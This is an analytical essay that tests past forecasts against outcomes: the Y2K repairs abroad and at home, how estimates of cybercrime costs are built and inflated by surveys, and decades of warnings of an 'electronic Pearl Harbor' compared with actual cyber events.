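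It reported that most fixes abroad were temporary clock rollbacks. Countries that used them did some work, but setting a clock back is a much smaller job than rewriting the software. The success of rollbacks supports Quiggin's view that many owners could have avoided trouble cheaply.

According to the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. People expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few pennies as automated tools improved. Late starters could therefore do the same work for much less money, so their low spending does not prove that they made few repairs.

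Countries that started later also had less to check. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview published by the US government's Office of International Information Programs, the government's Y2K coordinator, John Koskinen, gave the example of lifts. Engineers had feared that lifts would stop, but about a year of testing showed that they had no Y2K problem, so countries that started later could skip that work. In mid-1999 US regulators and chemical manufacturers similarly published a list of the systems at risk in chemical plants, with instructions for fixing them.

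Some companies helped others directly. Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget paid for work with its Asian suppliers and for extra support for radio and paging networks in Italy, according to the New York Times News Service report. A warning could also be enough to prevent harm. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an aluminium plant whose control software failed on 31 December 1996 because it could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. The failure damaged equipment and delayed production. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control.

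Capers Jones, whose firm had published the $1.6 trillion Y2K estimate, thought the Internet explained much of the good result. *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages* (Jones, 2000) estimated that by early 1999 at least 500 major websites held a million pages of Y2K information. Jones wrote that without the Internet, problems might have been at least ten times as common. He had an earlier forecast to defend, and the tenfold figure is an expert's guess, since he gave no data or calculation for it.

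Quiggin had two answers to the claim that late starters benefited from other people's work. He argued that if safety required detailed checks of vast numbers of devices, late starters could not have just copied the results. And if copying did work, Australia should have waited and copied too. The lift example is a good reply to his first point, because one set of tests could spare many owners from checking. His second point is reasonable advice for one country, but somebody had to find the faults and develop the tools. Koskinen thought large banks would never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999.

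The claim that countries made late repairs predates January 2000. From September 1999, the Cooperation Center predicted few serious disruptions, if any, based on reports from the national coordinators. At the time, a US analyst called the idea that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready "ridiculous", according to Computerworld's *Y2K glitches likely, impact limited*. The Center's forecast was right, but it would also have been right if those countries had needed few repairs.

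### How little the unprepared countries did

Italy did less than the United States, but it did not ignore the problem. Thomas, an engineer who led Deloitte's international Y2K services in the 1990s, quotes the Cooperation Center's figures for 1999 spending per telephone line, which the Center used as a rough measure of how many digital systems each country had. That year, as repairs were becoming cheaper, the United States spent about $195 per line, Italy half that ($97) and Venezuela $38.

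Much of that work probably happened out of public view. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, wrote in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) that large Italian and Spanish companies had treated Y2K as a global business problem, even though their governments said less about it than Britain's. Taskforce 2000 had warned travellers away from Italy before the date, so it seems to have underestimated this work.

Other countries did far less repair work. Across 50 countries, the Center's spending figure ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Bulgaria is a poor guide to what would have happened in Sweden without repairs, even though it is closer to an example of a country that made none. Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries used manual or analogue controls, which Y2K did not affect. So the countries that spent least tended to have the least to repair, and none that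 spent as little as Bulgaria had computer systems like those of the United States.

Quiggin replied that computers were everywhere in Italy, though there were fewer than in the United States. He added that, by the usual account of Y2K, countries with old mainframes and software should have had the worst trouble. This is a fair objection to dismissing Italy as backward. But the danger also depended on how many systems a country had and how closely they were connected, and the United States had about a quarter of the world's computers.

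IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries to estimate how much Y2K spending was unnecessary, and used Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to judge what would have happened with less preparation. Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers* reports that IDC put the overspend at $66 billion to $76 billion, between a fifth and a quarter of the $320 billion it thought the world had spent. That is far less than Quiggin's "most". But the low-spending countries had such different systems that the estimate is weak evidence for either side.

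### Failures that nobody reported

If unprepared organisations had hidden many failures, Quiggin's comparison would make them look safer than they were. There is some evidence of this. The Senate committee's list for Italy includes computer failures at courts in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari that lost its 1999 data, and problems in 20 small-town governments. More than 15% of small businesses in France had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems. Surveys in Britain found computer failures at about 5% of private firms.

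Britain had run a large campaign to prepare small firms, so its lower rate could mean that preparation worked. But the committee did not verify these reports, and the two figures may count different things. The figures also partly support fix on failure, because many French firms had faults and no wave of closures followed.

The US government's account was similar. In its final report, which Quiggin quotes, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion said that over 70% of companies in surveys had had Y2K faults before the new year. The public had noticed almost none of them. The council concluded that firms could fix most faults without inconveniencing anyone, and Quiggin took this as an admission that fix on failure had worked for small businesses.

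Lists of failures can also include events that Y2K did not cause. The Senate committee's list includes a half-hour power cut in Nevada and several problems with emergency telephone lines. According to Computerworld's *Y2K: More Signs of the Time*, connections to US emergency call centres normally failed somewhere nearly every week, and over the previous three years bad weather or faulty equipment had cut power to almost 1.7 million customers in the United States and Canada around the new year.

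The timing also hid some failures. Y2K managers at a conference in late January 2000 heard that people had switched off a lot of equipment on New Year's Eve (Umpleby, 2001). By one report, electricity use was a third of normal. Some power equipment failed, but low demand made it easy to get electricity from elsewhere. The same faults could have caused more trouble on a busy working day.

Other faults produced wrong answers while the systems kept running. Thomas describes a computer system used by nine British hospitals that miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth from January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Nobody discovered the fault until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fix on failure is a bad policy for a system like this because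 nobody knows it has failed. But unnoticed errors are unlikely to account for a missing trillion dollars, since losses that large would have appeared in company accounts or economic statistics.

### Large central systems

The best evidence that repairs prevented harm comes from large systems that failed in tests. In 1998 a Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. Chrysler moved the clocks forward at a car plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. Los Angeles County checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay its staff or people on benefits.

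The tests show that the faults were real and that some would have interrupted important services, but a system that failed a test would not necessarily have caused a disaster. A reactor that shuts down stops producing power, for example, but shutting down is usually the safe response. Quiggin points out that engineers design many critical systems to fail safely like this.

Banks had the least time to wait for failures before starting repairs. In 1986, Anderson worked for a British bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before 2000, followed by 90-day deposits and finally ordinary current accounts. The bank installed the software anyway and modified it heavily, so it later had to remove most of its changes before it could install the corrected version. The repair was very expensive. A bank that waited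 for the first deposits to fail would have had six months before 2000 to finish repairs that could take years.

Koskinen went much further, saying that if work had stopped in early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000 and payroll systems would have stopped. This is a direct estimate of unmitigated harm, but it is based on his conversations with experts and companies, many of whom had led or paid for the repairs. The Cooperation Center agreed that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely. Neither estimated how long the systems would have been down, which matters most for the total loss.

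Guenier defended the spending as a kind of insurance, but he also raised a problem for his own side: large computer projects often finish late and miss things, yet few major Y2K problems had occurred. Jones wrote that tests for date faults had seldom found more than 95% of them. Many faults must therefore have remained in repaired systems, and the ones that appeared mostly caused late payments, double charges and wrong dates. This suggests that a typical remaining fault did limited damage. The original faults could have done more damage if left alone, because organisations repaired their most important systems first and had staff ready to deal with the faults that remained.

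### Small firms and embedded chips

Small firms could survive more easily without their computers. A firm that sends a few dozen invoices can write them by hand for a week, but a benefits agency can't process payments to millions of recipients that way. Koskinen accepted that many smaller organisations had improvised last-minute fixes and "seem to have gotten through it well". Some small firms depended on one machine or one large customer, but Anderson expected them to be a minority.

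Most embedded chips needed no repair. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those had a date problem, or about three controllers. Koskinen said that most of the world's 30 billion to 50 billion chips turned out not to depend on the date.

A few control systems needed work. In Koskinen's example, airport runway lights were safe, but the system that switched them on and off used the date. But the Cooperation Center found that in power and telephone equipment, a Y2K "failure" often meant wrong information for managers rather than a loss of service.

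### How much of the gap repairs could explain

For banks, payment systems, large payrolls and benefits agencies, repairs could explain most of the gap between the forecasts of 1997 and 1998 and what happened. If the work had stopped after early 1998, these services could plausibly have been interrupted for days or weeks in several rich countries. The evidence does not show whether there would also have been a recession, because nobody observed a large, computer-dependent economy that had left its central systems unrepaired.

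Repairs can explain little of the gap between predicted and actual harm for small firms, schools and embedded chips. Many small organisations did almost nothing and recovered quickly, though they benefited from the work of their banks and suppliers. Most chips were never at risk. In these cases the forecasters mainly overestimated how many systems would fail, or how much each failure would cost.

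Repairs are an even weaker defence of forecasts made in late 1999, such as Nick Gogerty's forecast of $1.1 trillion in damage. Late repairs and clock rollbacks abroad could explain part of his error. But even if that work cut the damage tenfold, from $100 billion to $10 billion, the damage without it would still have been less than a tenth of what he forecast.

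## Estimates of what internet crime costs

Unlike Y2K forecasts, forecasts of internet crime losses have no set date when they can be checked. Thieves take money online every day, most victims never report it, and nobody publishes a final total. Anyone checking a forecast usually has only another estimate to compare it with, so it matters how analysts produce the estimates.

### Worms and viruses

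The first large damage figures were for worms and viruses, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Estimates for the Morris worm of 1988 ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. Computer Economics, a US research firm, put the damage from the ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 at $8.75 billion and from the Code Red worm of 2001 at about $2.6 billion. The firm added the cost of cleaning infected machines to the value of lost working time.

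Analysts can easily overstate the number of infected computers. Anderson, Barton and colleagues warned in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) that many estimates actually counted internet addresses. One computer can use many addresses, so these estimates were often about ten times too high. When Dutch police shut down Bredolab, a network of infected computers, early claims put its size at 30 million machines, but the evidence suggested about 3 million.

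The cost per machine is just as uncertain. In a 2007 survey, US households put their yearly repair costs from malicious software at about $5 billion, or $100 per broadband subscriber, but that included the full price of new computers bought to replace infected ones. A German call centre that helped people clean their machines notified 315,518 users in its first year and cost about €2 million, or roughly €6 per user. Fewer than 1% needed help by telephone. The €6 excludes the users' own time, but most just ran an automatic tool.

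Lost working time is even harder to value. An office that loses its email for a morning may catch up in the afternoon, but multiplying the hours of the outage by wages counts the whole morning as lost.

Firms that sold security advice also had a reason to prefer high figures. The London firm mi2g published damage estimates for many attacks, and in 2002 the technology news site The Register ran an article asking why mi2g was so unpopular. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites that article among its sources when it warns that security companies may inflate damage figures to get publicity.

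Estimates still differ widely despite better records. Lukosiute and her co-authors give $10 billion as a high estimate for WannaCry, a worm that locked computers and demanded payment in 2017. Clayton (2019), in *Plus Ça Change*, put WannaCry and that year's NotPetya attack together at perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. He also noted that a Taiwanese chipmaker, measuring its own losses from an infection, first reported $255 million and later cut the figure to $84 million.

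### How one survey answer becomes billions of dollars

Most estimates of internet crime in the 2000s came from surveys. A researcher asks a sample of people how much they lost, works out the average and multiplies it by the population. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed how badly this can go wrong. In a survey of 1,000 people scaled to 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people. If one of them claims a loss of $50,000, the calculation is:

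200,000 × $50,000 = $10 billion

The estimate rises by $10 billion whether or not the claim is true. A single claim of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion.

False answers do not cancel out, because a loss cannot be less than zero. Someone who lost $100 can understate it by at most $100, but can overstate it by any amount. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had this problem in a 2006 identity theft survey of 4,917 people. It estimated total losses at $15.6 billion after excluding two answers that would have added $37.3 billion.

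The FTC's estimates were $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. If it had kept the two answers, its 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, close to the others. Identity theft may therefore appear to have fallen in 2006 only because someone checked two answers that year.

Crime surveys also include few victims. If a crime affects 2% of people, a survey of 1,000 will include about 20 victims, and a few of them will have suffered most of the losses. In 2006 the consultancy Gartner surveyed about 4,000 people on phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or bank details. About 128 said they had been victims. Florêncio and Herley calculated that roughly 59% of the losses would come from the 1% of those victims who lost the most, or about one person.

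Two other problems are worse for rare crimes. If victims are five times as likely as other people to answer the survey, the estimated crime rate will be about five times too high. And if 1% of people are victims and another 1% make up losses, half of the reported total could be false.

Surveys can also underestimate losses, because they usually miss the few people who lose the most. If losses were as unequal as US wealth, the top 0.01% of people would bear about 11% of the total, and a survey of 1,000 people would have a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. Most such surveys would give estimates that were somewhat too low, and the few that included one of these people would give estimates that were far too high.

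Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever" was possible in the surveys they examined. Shostack (2011), whose criticism of security surveys they had quoted, wanted to make a small exception in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*. Florêncio and Herley's verdict is fair for surveys that publish only a total. A survey is more useful if its researchers use a large sample, publish the median loss as well as the average, and check the largest answers.

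### Estimates for each type of crime

In February 2011 the security company Detica estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of national output. It estimated that companies lost £21 billion of this, mostly through espionage and the theft of business secrets. Many experts and journalists disbelieved the figure, and the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked for an independent review. This led to the 2012 study by Anderson and colleagues, whose leader, Ross Anderson, had helped to survey Cambridge University's systems for Y2K.

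The researchers looked for the best data on each type of crime and separated three kinds of cost. Direct losses are what victims lose, including stolen money and the time they spend recovering their accounts. Indirect losses fall on society, such as when people avoid online banking because they fear fraud. Defence costs are what people spend on prevention, such as antivirus software and policing. The researchers counted networks of infected computers separately, because many crimes use the same network and including its cost under each crime would count it more than once.

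Where they had data only for Britain or only for the world, they usually assumed that Britain's share of the cost was 5%, the same as its share of world output. The table gives some of their worldwide estimates.

| Item | Kind of cost | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing for bank details | Direct | $0.3 billion |
| Advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay to receive money that never comes | Direct | $1 billion |
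| Payment card fraud, online and offline | Direct | $9.2 billion |
| Business lost because shoppers and merchants fear card fraud | Indirect | $30 billion |
| Cleaning infected computers | Indirect | $10 billion |
| Antivirus software | Defence | $3.4 billion |
| Companies' general security | Defence | $10 billion |
| Tax fraud | Direct | $125 billion |

Tax fraud is in the table because people increasingly file their taxes online, so it fits the European Commission's definition of cybercrime. Including it greatly raises any total, because tax and welfare fraud cost Britain $13.9 billion a year, about 80 times the $170 million cost of crimes that exist only because of the internet. Anderson and colleagues refused to publish a grand total because they expected people to quote it without the caveats.

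The large figures in the table are also the least certain. They include purchases that people were too nervous to make, which nobody counts the way banks count card fraud. The researchers described their $10 billion estimate for companies' general security as probably right only to an order of magnitude. Errors of that size would not overturn their main finding, which is that the indirect and defence costs of new computer crimes were at least ten times what criminals earned from them. For example, one network of infected computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam.

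The researchers repeated the study seven years later, with some changes to the team. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) found much the same pattern. Tax and welfare fraud cost a typical citizen hundreds of dollars a year, payment fraud cost tens of dollars, and new computer crimes cost tens of cents. Surveys in several countries had also confirmed a 2012 guess that about half of all property crime was online.

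Individual crimes had changed much more. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for more things electronically. Clayton, who worked on both studies, reported that fake antivirus software had almost disappeared, while scams offering bogus technical support were growing fast. According to the research group's own summary, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2019), sales of counterfeit medicines and pirated software, music and video had fallen.

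The biggest change was in business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $226 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2018. The 2018 figure is about $4 per person in the United States, far above the "tens of cents" for new computer crimes. The overall pattern stayed the same only if this fraud counts as payment fraud. *Research Redux* (Woods, 2023) raises the same question about how to classify it.

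### The trillion-dollar figures

In 2009 the antivirus company McAfee put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $1 trillion a year. In March that year AT&T's security chief told the US Senate that cybercriminals' revenue was also $1 trillion. Cost and revenue are very different amounts, because criminals usually earn much less than their victims lose. Florêncio and Herley found that public claims over about two years ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion, a factor of almost 1,800.

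In 2014, *Net Losses*, a report by McAfee and the Washington research institute CSIS, put the likely cost at more than $400 billion, which was lower than McAfee's 2009 figure. The range was $375 billion to $575 billion, including stolen intellectual property and lost opportunities. Internet use had grown since 2009, so a change of method explains the lower figure better than a drop in crime does.

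The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures made the best-known forecast, that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security company, notes that the forecast assumed growth of 15% a year and counted many kinds of cost, including stolen intellectual property and lost productivity. Cybersecurity Ventures had predicted $8 trillion for 2023, and two years of 15% growth would raise that to $10.6 trillion, so the forecast is no more reliable than the $8 trillion figure. A contributor to the online discussion *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?* traced that figure to a report that did not specify which costs it included.

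Cybersecurity Ventures has not published a measured outcome for 2025 to compare with its forecast. Its publication, Cybercrime Magazine, was still repeating the forecast in February 2026, when *The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects Of Cybercrime* cited a BitGuardian blog post that called the forecast a "pivotal benchmark".

The best available check comes from Lukosiute and colleagues, who reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Cybersecurity Ventures' forecast of $10.5 trillion is 21 times their central estimate, a log error of 1.32, and more than ten times the top of their range. Part of the gap is a difference in definition, because Cybersecurity Ventures included indirect costs and Lukosiute and colleagues did not.

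The $500 billion estimate has three parts. Companies' losses and repair costs make up $200 billion, scaled up from a British government survey. Individuals' losses make up another $200 billion, scaled up from a US survey of about 10,000 adults. The last $100 billion is defence spending, calculated as half of the roughly $200 billion that the world spends on cybersecurity, on the assumption that the other half goes towards responding to attacks.

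Florêncio and Herley's objection applies to this estimate too. In the US survey, bank and card fraud made up 78% of the average loss, and only about 108 respondents had lost money to it. Once scaled up, one false claim of $50,000 would add about $21 billion to the worldwide figure. The result also depends on how much crime the survey covered. Its six types of crime made up about 30% of individual complaints to the FBI in 2019 but only 14% in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues divide by 30%. Dividing by 14% would raise their estimate of people's losses from about $200 billion to more than $400 billion, although the total would still be within their range.

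The British survey's estimate could instead be too low. Its cost figures include fewer than 80 companies with at least 250 employees, so they could easily miss a very large loss at a very large company.

### Reported losses and the true total

The FBI's total of $20.9 billion for 2025 covers only reported losses, though it does not depend on a survey sample. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre said that 10% to 12% of US victims in 2016 filed complaints, and British estimates of reporting rates are similar. If victims reported 10% to 18% of all losses in 2025, the US total was between $116 billion and $209 billion.

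That is probably too high, because people who lose more are more likely to report it, and some victims get their money back. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore assume that between 10% and 90% of losses are reported, which gives a US range of $23 billion to $209 billion for 2025. The world economy is about 3.8 times the size of the US economy, so scaling up the US range gives about $90 billion to $800 billion worldwide. These figures cover direct losses only.

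The table lists the steps needed to get from the FBI's figure to $10.5 trillion. It uses the lowest of these reporting rates, which favours the $10.5 trillion figure. The third step uses Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate that direct losses were about $275 billion of the $500 billion.

| Step | Multiply by | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States to the world | 3.8 | 0.58 |
| From reported losses to all direct losses | 10 | 1.00 |
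| Adding response and defence costs | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| Remaining gap | 7.3 | 0.86 |
| Whole gap | 502 | 2.70 |

The first and third steps reflect differences in definition, since the FBI never meant to measure worldwide losses or the cost of prevention. Together they account for 0.84 of the 2.70 orders of magnitude. Under-reporting accounts for at most another 1.00. The remaining factor of seven combines indirect costs and overstatement, and Cybersecurity Ventures' total is too vaguely defined to separate the two exactly.

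A rough calculation suggests that most of the gap between the forecast and Lukosiute and colleagues' total is overstatement. In the 2012 study, indirect losses from card fraud were about three times the fraud itself. If the same ratio held for all internet crime, indirect losses would be about $825 billion a year and the total would rise to $1.3 trillion. The forecast would still be eight times as large. Stolen business secrets and similar losses would have to add about $9 trillion a year, close to a tenth of world output, to close the gap. Clayton found no compelling evidence in 2019 for the size of losses from industrial espionage.

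Records of individual breaches also point to lower costs. In 2016 Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined about 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its yearly revenue. Such records mostly cover incidents that became public, so the typical unrecorded incident probably cost even less. But losses from breaches are heavy-tailed, so the average is much higher than the typical cost. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that extreme losses had quadrupled in size since 2017, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

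An analyst who carelessly scales up the same kind of record can produce a huge total. In 2018 RAND published three models of worldwide cyber risk, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. RAND based the largest total on about 900 incidents with known costs, and assumed that every company in an industry would lose the same share of its revenue as the companies in the database. The other two models left out the probability of an attack. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore treat all three totals as estimates of the most that companies could lose.

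Insurance claims are better evidence of actual losses because insurers check claims before paying. But claims data leave out uninsured companies and losses that policies don't cover. Woods, writing for the insurer Coalition, estimates that the wave of ransomware attacks that began around 2019 led to billions of dollars in claims. That is a small fraction of $10.5 trillion but far more than researchers had expected from ransomware.

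### Underestimates of ransomware and online fraud

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The 2012 study left it out, although criminals were already collecting ransoms through prepaid cards. The 2019 study put its cost at "well over $10 million", using data collected no later than 2017. One of its sources had found $16 million in ransom payments over two years. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites a figure from the analysis firm Chainalysis of $813 million in ransom payments for 2024, which is about 100 times the earlier yearly rate.

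The 2019 researchers knew that payments were only part of the cost, and suggested that total direct losses might be 10 to 100 times as high, or $80 million to $800 million a year. Even the top of this range was too low for the years that followed, when insurance claims alone reached billions.

Official figures also missed most of the cost. The FBI recorded $8.9 million in ransomware losses for 2019, which Mimecast's *Business Email Compromise Causes U.S. Companies to Lose $1.7B* called a likely understatement. According to Tech Monitor, the security firm Emsisoft estimated that ransomware cost the United States $9 billion that year, about 1,000 times the FBI's figure. The FBI's figure leaves out repair costs, and many companies never reported attacks. But Emsisoft had little public data to work from.

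Cybersecurity Ventures predicted the growth of ransomware better than the academics did. In 2019 it forecast that ransomware damage would reach $20 billion in 2021, up from $325 million in 2015, according to BusinessMirror's *2019 Cybersecurity Almanac* (2019). That amount is as hard to check as the company's other totals, but the company was right to expect a rapid rise. Careful researchers who count only documented losses will notice a new crime late, because the documents take years to appear.

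In July 2019 Clayton made a different mistake, predicting that business email compromise would fall in the medium term, "once the accountants regain the upper hand". Losses reported to the FBI instead rose from $1.3 billion in 2018 to more than $1.8 billion in 2020 and $2.7 billion in 2022. He also expected insurers to stop paying ransoms. He gave no dates for either prediction, so neither can be scored firmly.

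Fraud against individuals also grew quickly, especially fake investments in cryptocurrency. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia now force trafficked workers to run these scams, and the United Nations estimates the groups' revenue at $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year. Investment fraud was not among the six types of crime in the US survey of 2020, which is one reason those types' share of complaints fell by half.

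The $10.5 trillion forecast probably combined a starting figure that was far too high with a growth rate that was too low. Cybersecurity Ventures published it in 2020, when losses reported to the FBI were $4.2 billion, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021). At the forecast's growth rate of 15% a year, reported losses would have reached $8.4 billion by 2025. They reached $20.9 billion, growing about 38% a year, though some of the increase may come from victims reporting more often.

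## Forecasts of rare disasters: cyberattacks, reactors and the Space Shuttle

Forecasters of crippling cyberattacks, reactor meltdowns and Space Shuttle losses have had few or no disasters to compare with their predictions, whereas analysts of internet crime have many losses to count every day. Forecasters have overestimated some of these rare risks and underestimated others. US officials warned for decades of a cyber catastrophe that has not happened, while NASA's managers thought the Shuttle was more than a thousand times safer than it turned out to be.

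### Warnings of an electronic Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the computer security analyst Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 Americans, so the phrase implied mass death as well as disruption. The same year the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Computers at Risk*. Its committee knew of no successful systematic attack on critical computer systems, but saw reason to believe "that our luck will soon run out". The committee thought a future terrorist might "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb".

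The committee gave no probability and no date beyond "soon". It also made a more careful, conditional forecast that disruptions from accidents and poor quality control, as well as attacks, would increase unless people designed and used computers more responsibly.

By 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler was predicting that terrorists or hostile states could "shut down the whole banking system" from abroad, according to Sean Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), a critical history of such warnings.

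The official assessment was calmer. In *Critical Foundations* (1997), the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection wrote that it saw "no electronic disaster around the corner". It said nobody was forecasting a sudden, major attack on the United States "in the next few years", and it thought physical weapons such as bombs were probably still the greater danger. But it also thought the ability to do harm through networks was growing "at an alarming rate".

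Part of their evidence came from a military exercise in the summer of 1997. A team using hacking methods available on the internet spent three months probing unclassified Pentagon networks and broke into many of them. The exercise also included attacks on power and telephone companies, but the organisers scripted these and told participants that the attacks had worked. The exercise therefore showed that the Pentagon's networks were weak, but it didn't test whether hackers could cause a blackout.

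The Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that the commission wanted sweeping changes while admitting it had no evidence of an imminent threat (CCIA, 1997). No such attack came in the next few years, so both sides were right about the short term.

At a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing (*S. Hrg. 105-614*), one speaker said the country could not wait for an electronic Pearl Harbor before recognising the problem. An early sceptic replied in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the frightening scenarios had not come true.

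In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton traced the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" through 25 years of US debate, from 1991 to 2016. They found that speakers always described the attack as imminent but often did not make clear who would attack, and that government officials did most to spread the idea.

### The largest cyber events since 1991

Several large attacks and accidents did happen. The table lists the best-known ones, with two accidents for comparison.

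| Event | Cause | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Attack on an Iranian nuclear site | About 1,000 centrifuges |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Ransomware | A major US fuel pipeline closed for about six days; ransom of $4.4 million |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty security update | $5.4 billion for large US companies, by the insurer Parametrix's estimate |
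| Microsoft, November 2026 | Outage of about 24 hours | About $7 billion worldwide |

The malicious code Stuxnet destroyed industrial equipment, as pessimists in the 1990s had said such code could. Its creators, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, aimed it at one site, and it killed nobody. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand.

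NotPetya did far more financial damage. It entered companies through a Ukrainian accounting program and wiped computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk. The $10 billion estimate of its cost is uncertain, and Clayton's estimate was far lower. Even the higher figure was about one eight-thousandth of world output in 2017.

Colonial's managers closed the pipeline themselves after ransomware infected the company's business computers. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States, but the shortage ended within weeks.

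Some of the costliest events were accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. In November 2026, a failure at Microsoft took down its main products for about 24 hours (McGreevy, 2026, *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic service outage*). The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the Microsoft outage affected about 420 million people and that a nationwide halt to US flights on 13 November cost $1.9 billion (CFi.CN, 2026, *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害*). US losses from that month's outages came to more than $6 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters*). *Computers at Risk* was therefore right to warn of bad design and accidents, which many later warnings left out.

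In late 2026, hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, after a month of attacks that the press called "Black October" (Ma, 2026, *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*). Around the same time, a cyberattack on French supermarket chains shut down refrigerators, and prosecutors indicated that it had also started fires, according to AFP's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026).

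The evidence for a general surge is mixed. In the first nine months of 2026, criminals named 7,561 organisations on the sites where they threaten to leak stolen data, about 40% more than a year earlier. But US authorities published 16% fewer reports of data breaches in the first half of the year, according to Stevenson's *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (2026). One firm that helps victims saw three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier, while others saw little change, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026). None of these reports describes an attack that killed thousands of people or stopped a national economy.

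### Lawson's case against doom scenarios

Lawson accepts, for the sake of argument, that hackers could knock out power, banking and transport, but he disputes that this would lead to social and economic collapse. He criticises a scenario from a 2010 book by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake in which a cyberattack cripples all US infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands.

In the 1920s and 1930s, military planners made a similar prediction about bombing. They thought modern cities were so interdependent that air raids would quickly cause panic and paralysis. But during the Second World War, Britain, Germany and Italy increased their electricity generation. Even in Hiroshima, survivors restored power to some areas within a day, and a steel company restarted with a fifth of its workers.

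Lawson also uses the blackout of August 2003, which left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power for up to two days. It cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, but people did not panic, and ordinary citizens directed traffic in New York. He reports few if any deaths, with one source counting eleven. That count is probably too low, since a 2012 study by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone, mostly from causes other than accidents.

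This is strong evidence against panic and sudden collapse. It is weaker evidence about the amount of damage, because people can cope with a disaster that is still enormously destructive, as they did in the bombed cities. We can also infer little from it about a month-long national blackout, because hospitals, water companies and food shops rely on fuel and stocks that would run out.

As late as 2019, Lawson wrote that no cyberattack had come close to the predicted disasters (*Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*). But a rare event may not have happened yet. Goldman and Arquilla (2014), in *Cyber Analogies*, a report for US Cyber Command, called a mass-disruptive attack "a growing possibility" and pointed to weak defences and too few trained staff. Lawson quotes bombing theorists who had made the same argument when critics pointed out that city infrastructure had not collapsed. The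 theorists answered that this did not prove it could not collapse.

The reply is logically sound, but anyone can use it to defend any forecast indefinitely. Constant alarm also has drawbacks. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that such language distracts from risks that are already causing harm. Lawson and Middleton describe a similar complaint about 2016, when Russia interfered in the US election while Americans were watching for attacks on power stations. Calculating how much a record without disasters can rule out helps to decide between Lawson and his critics.

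### How little a quiet period proves

Suppose a disaster has the same chance, p, of happening each year, and each year is independent. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a quiet record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

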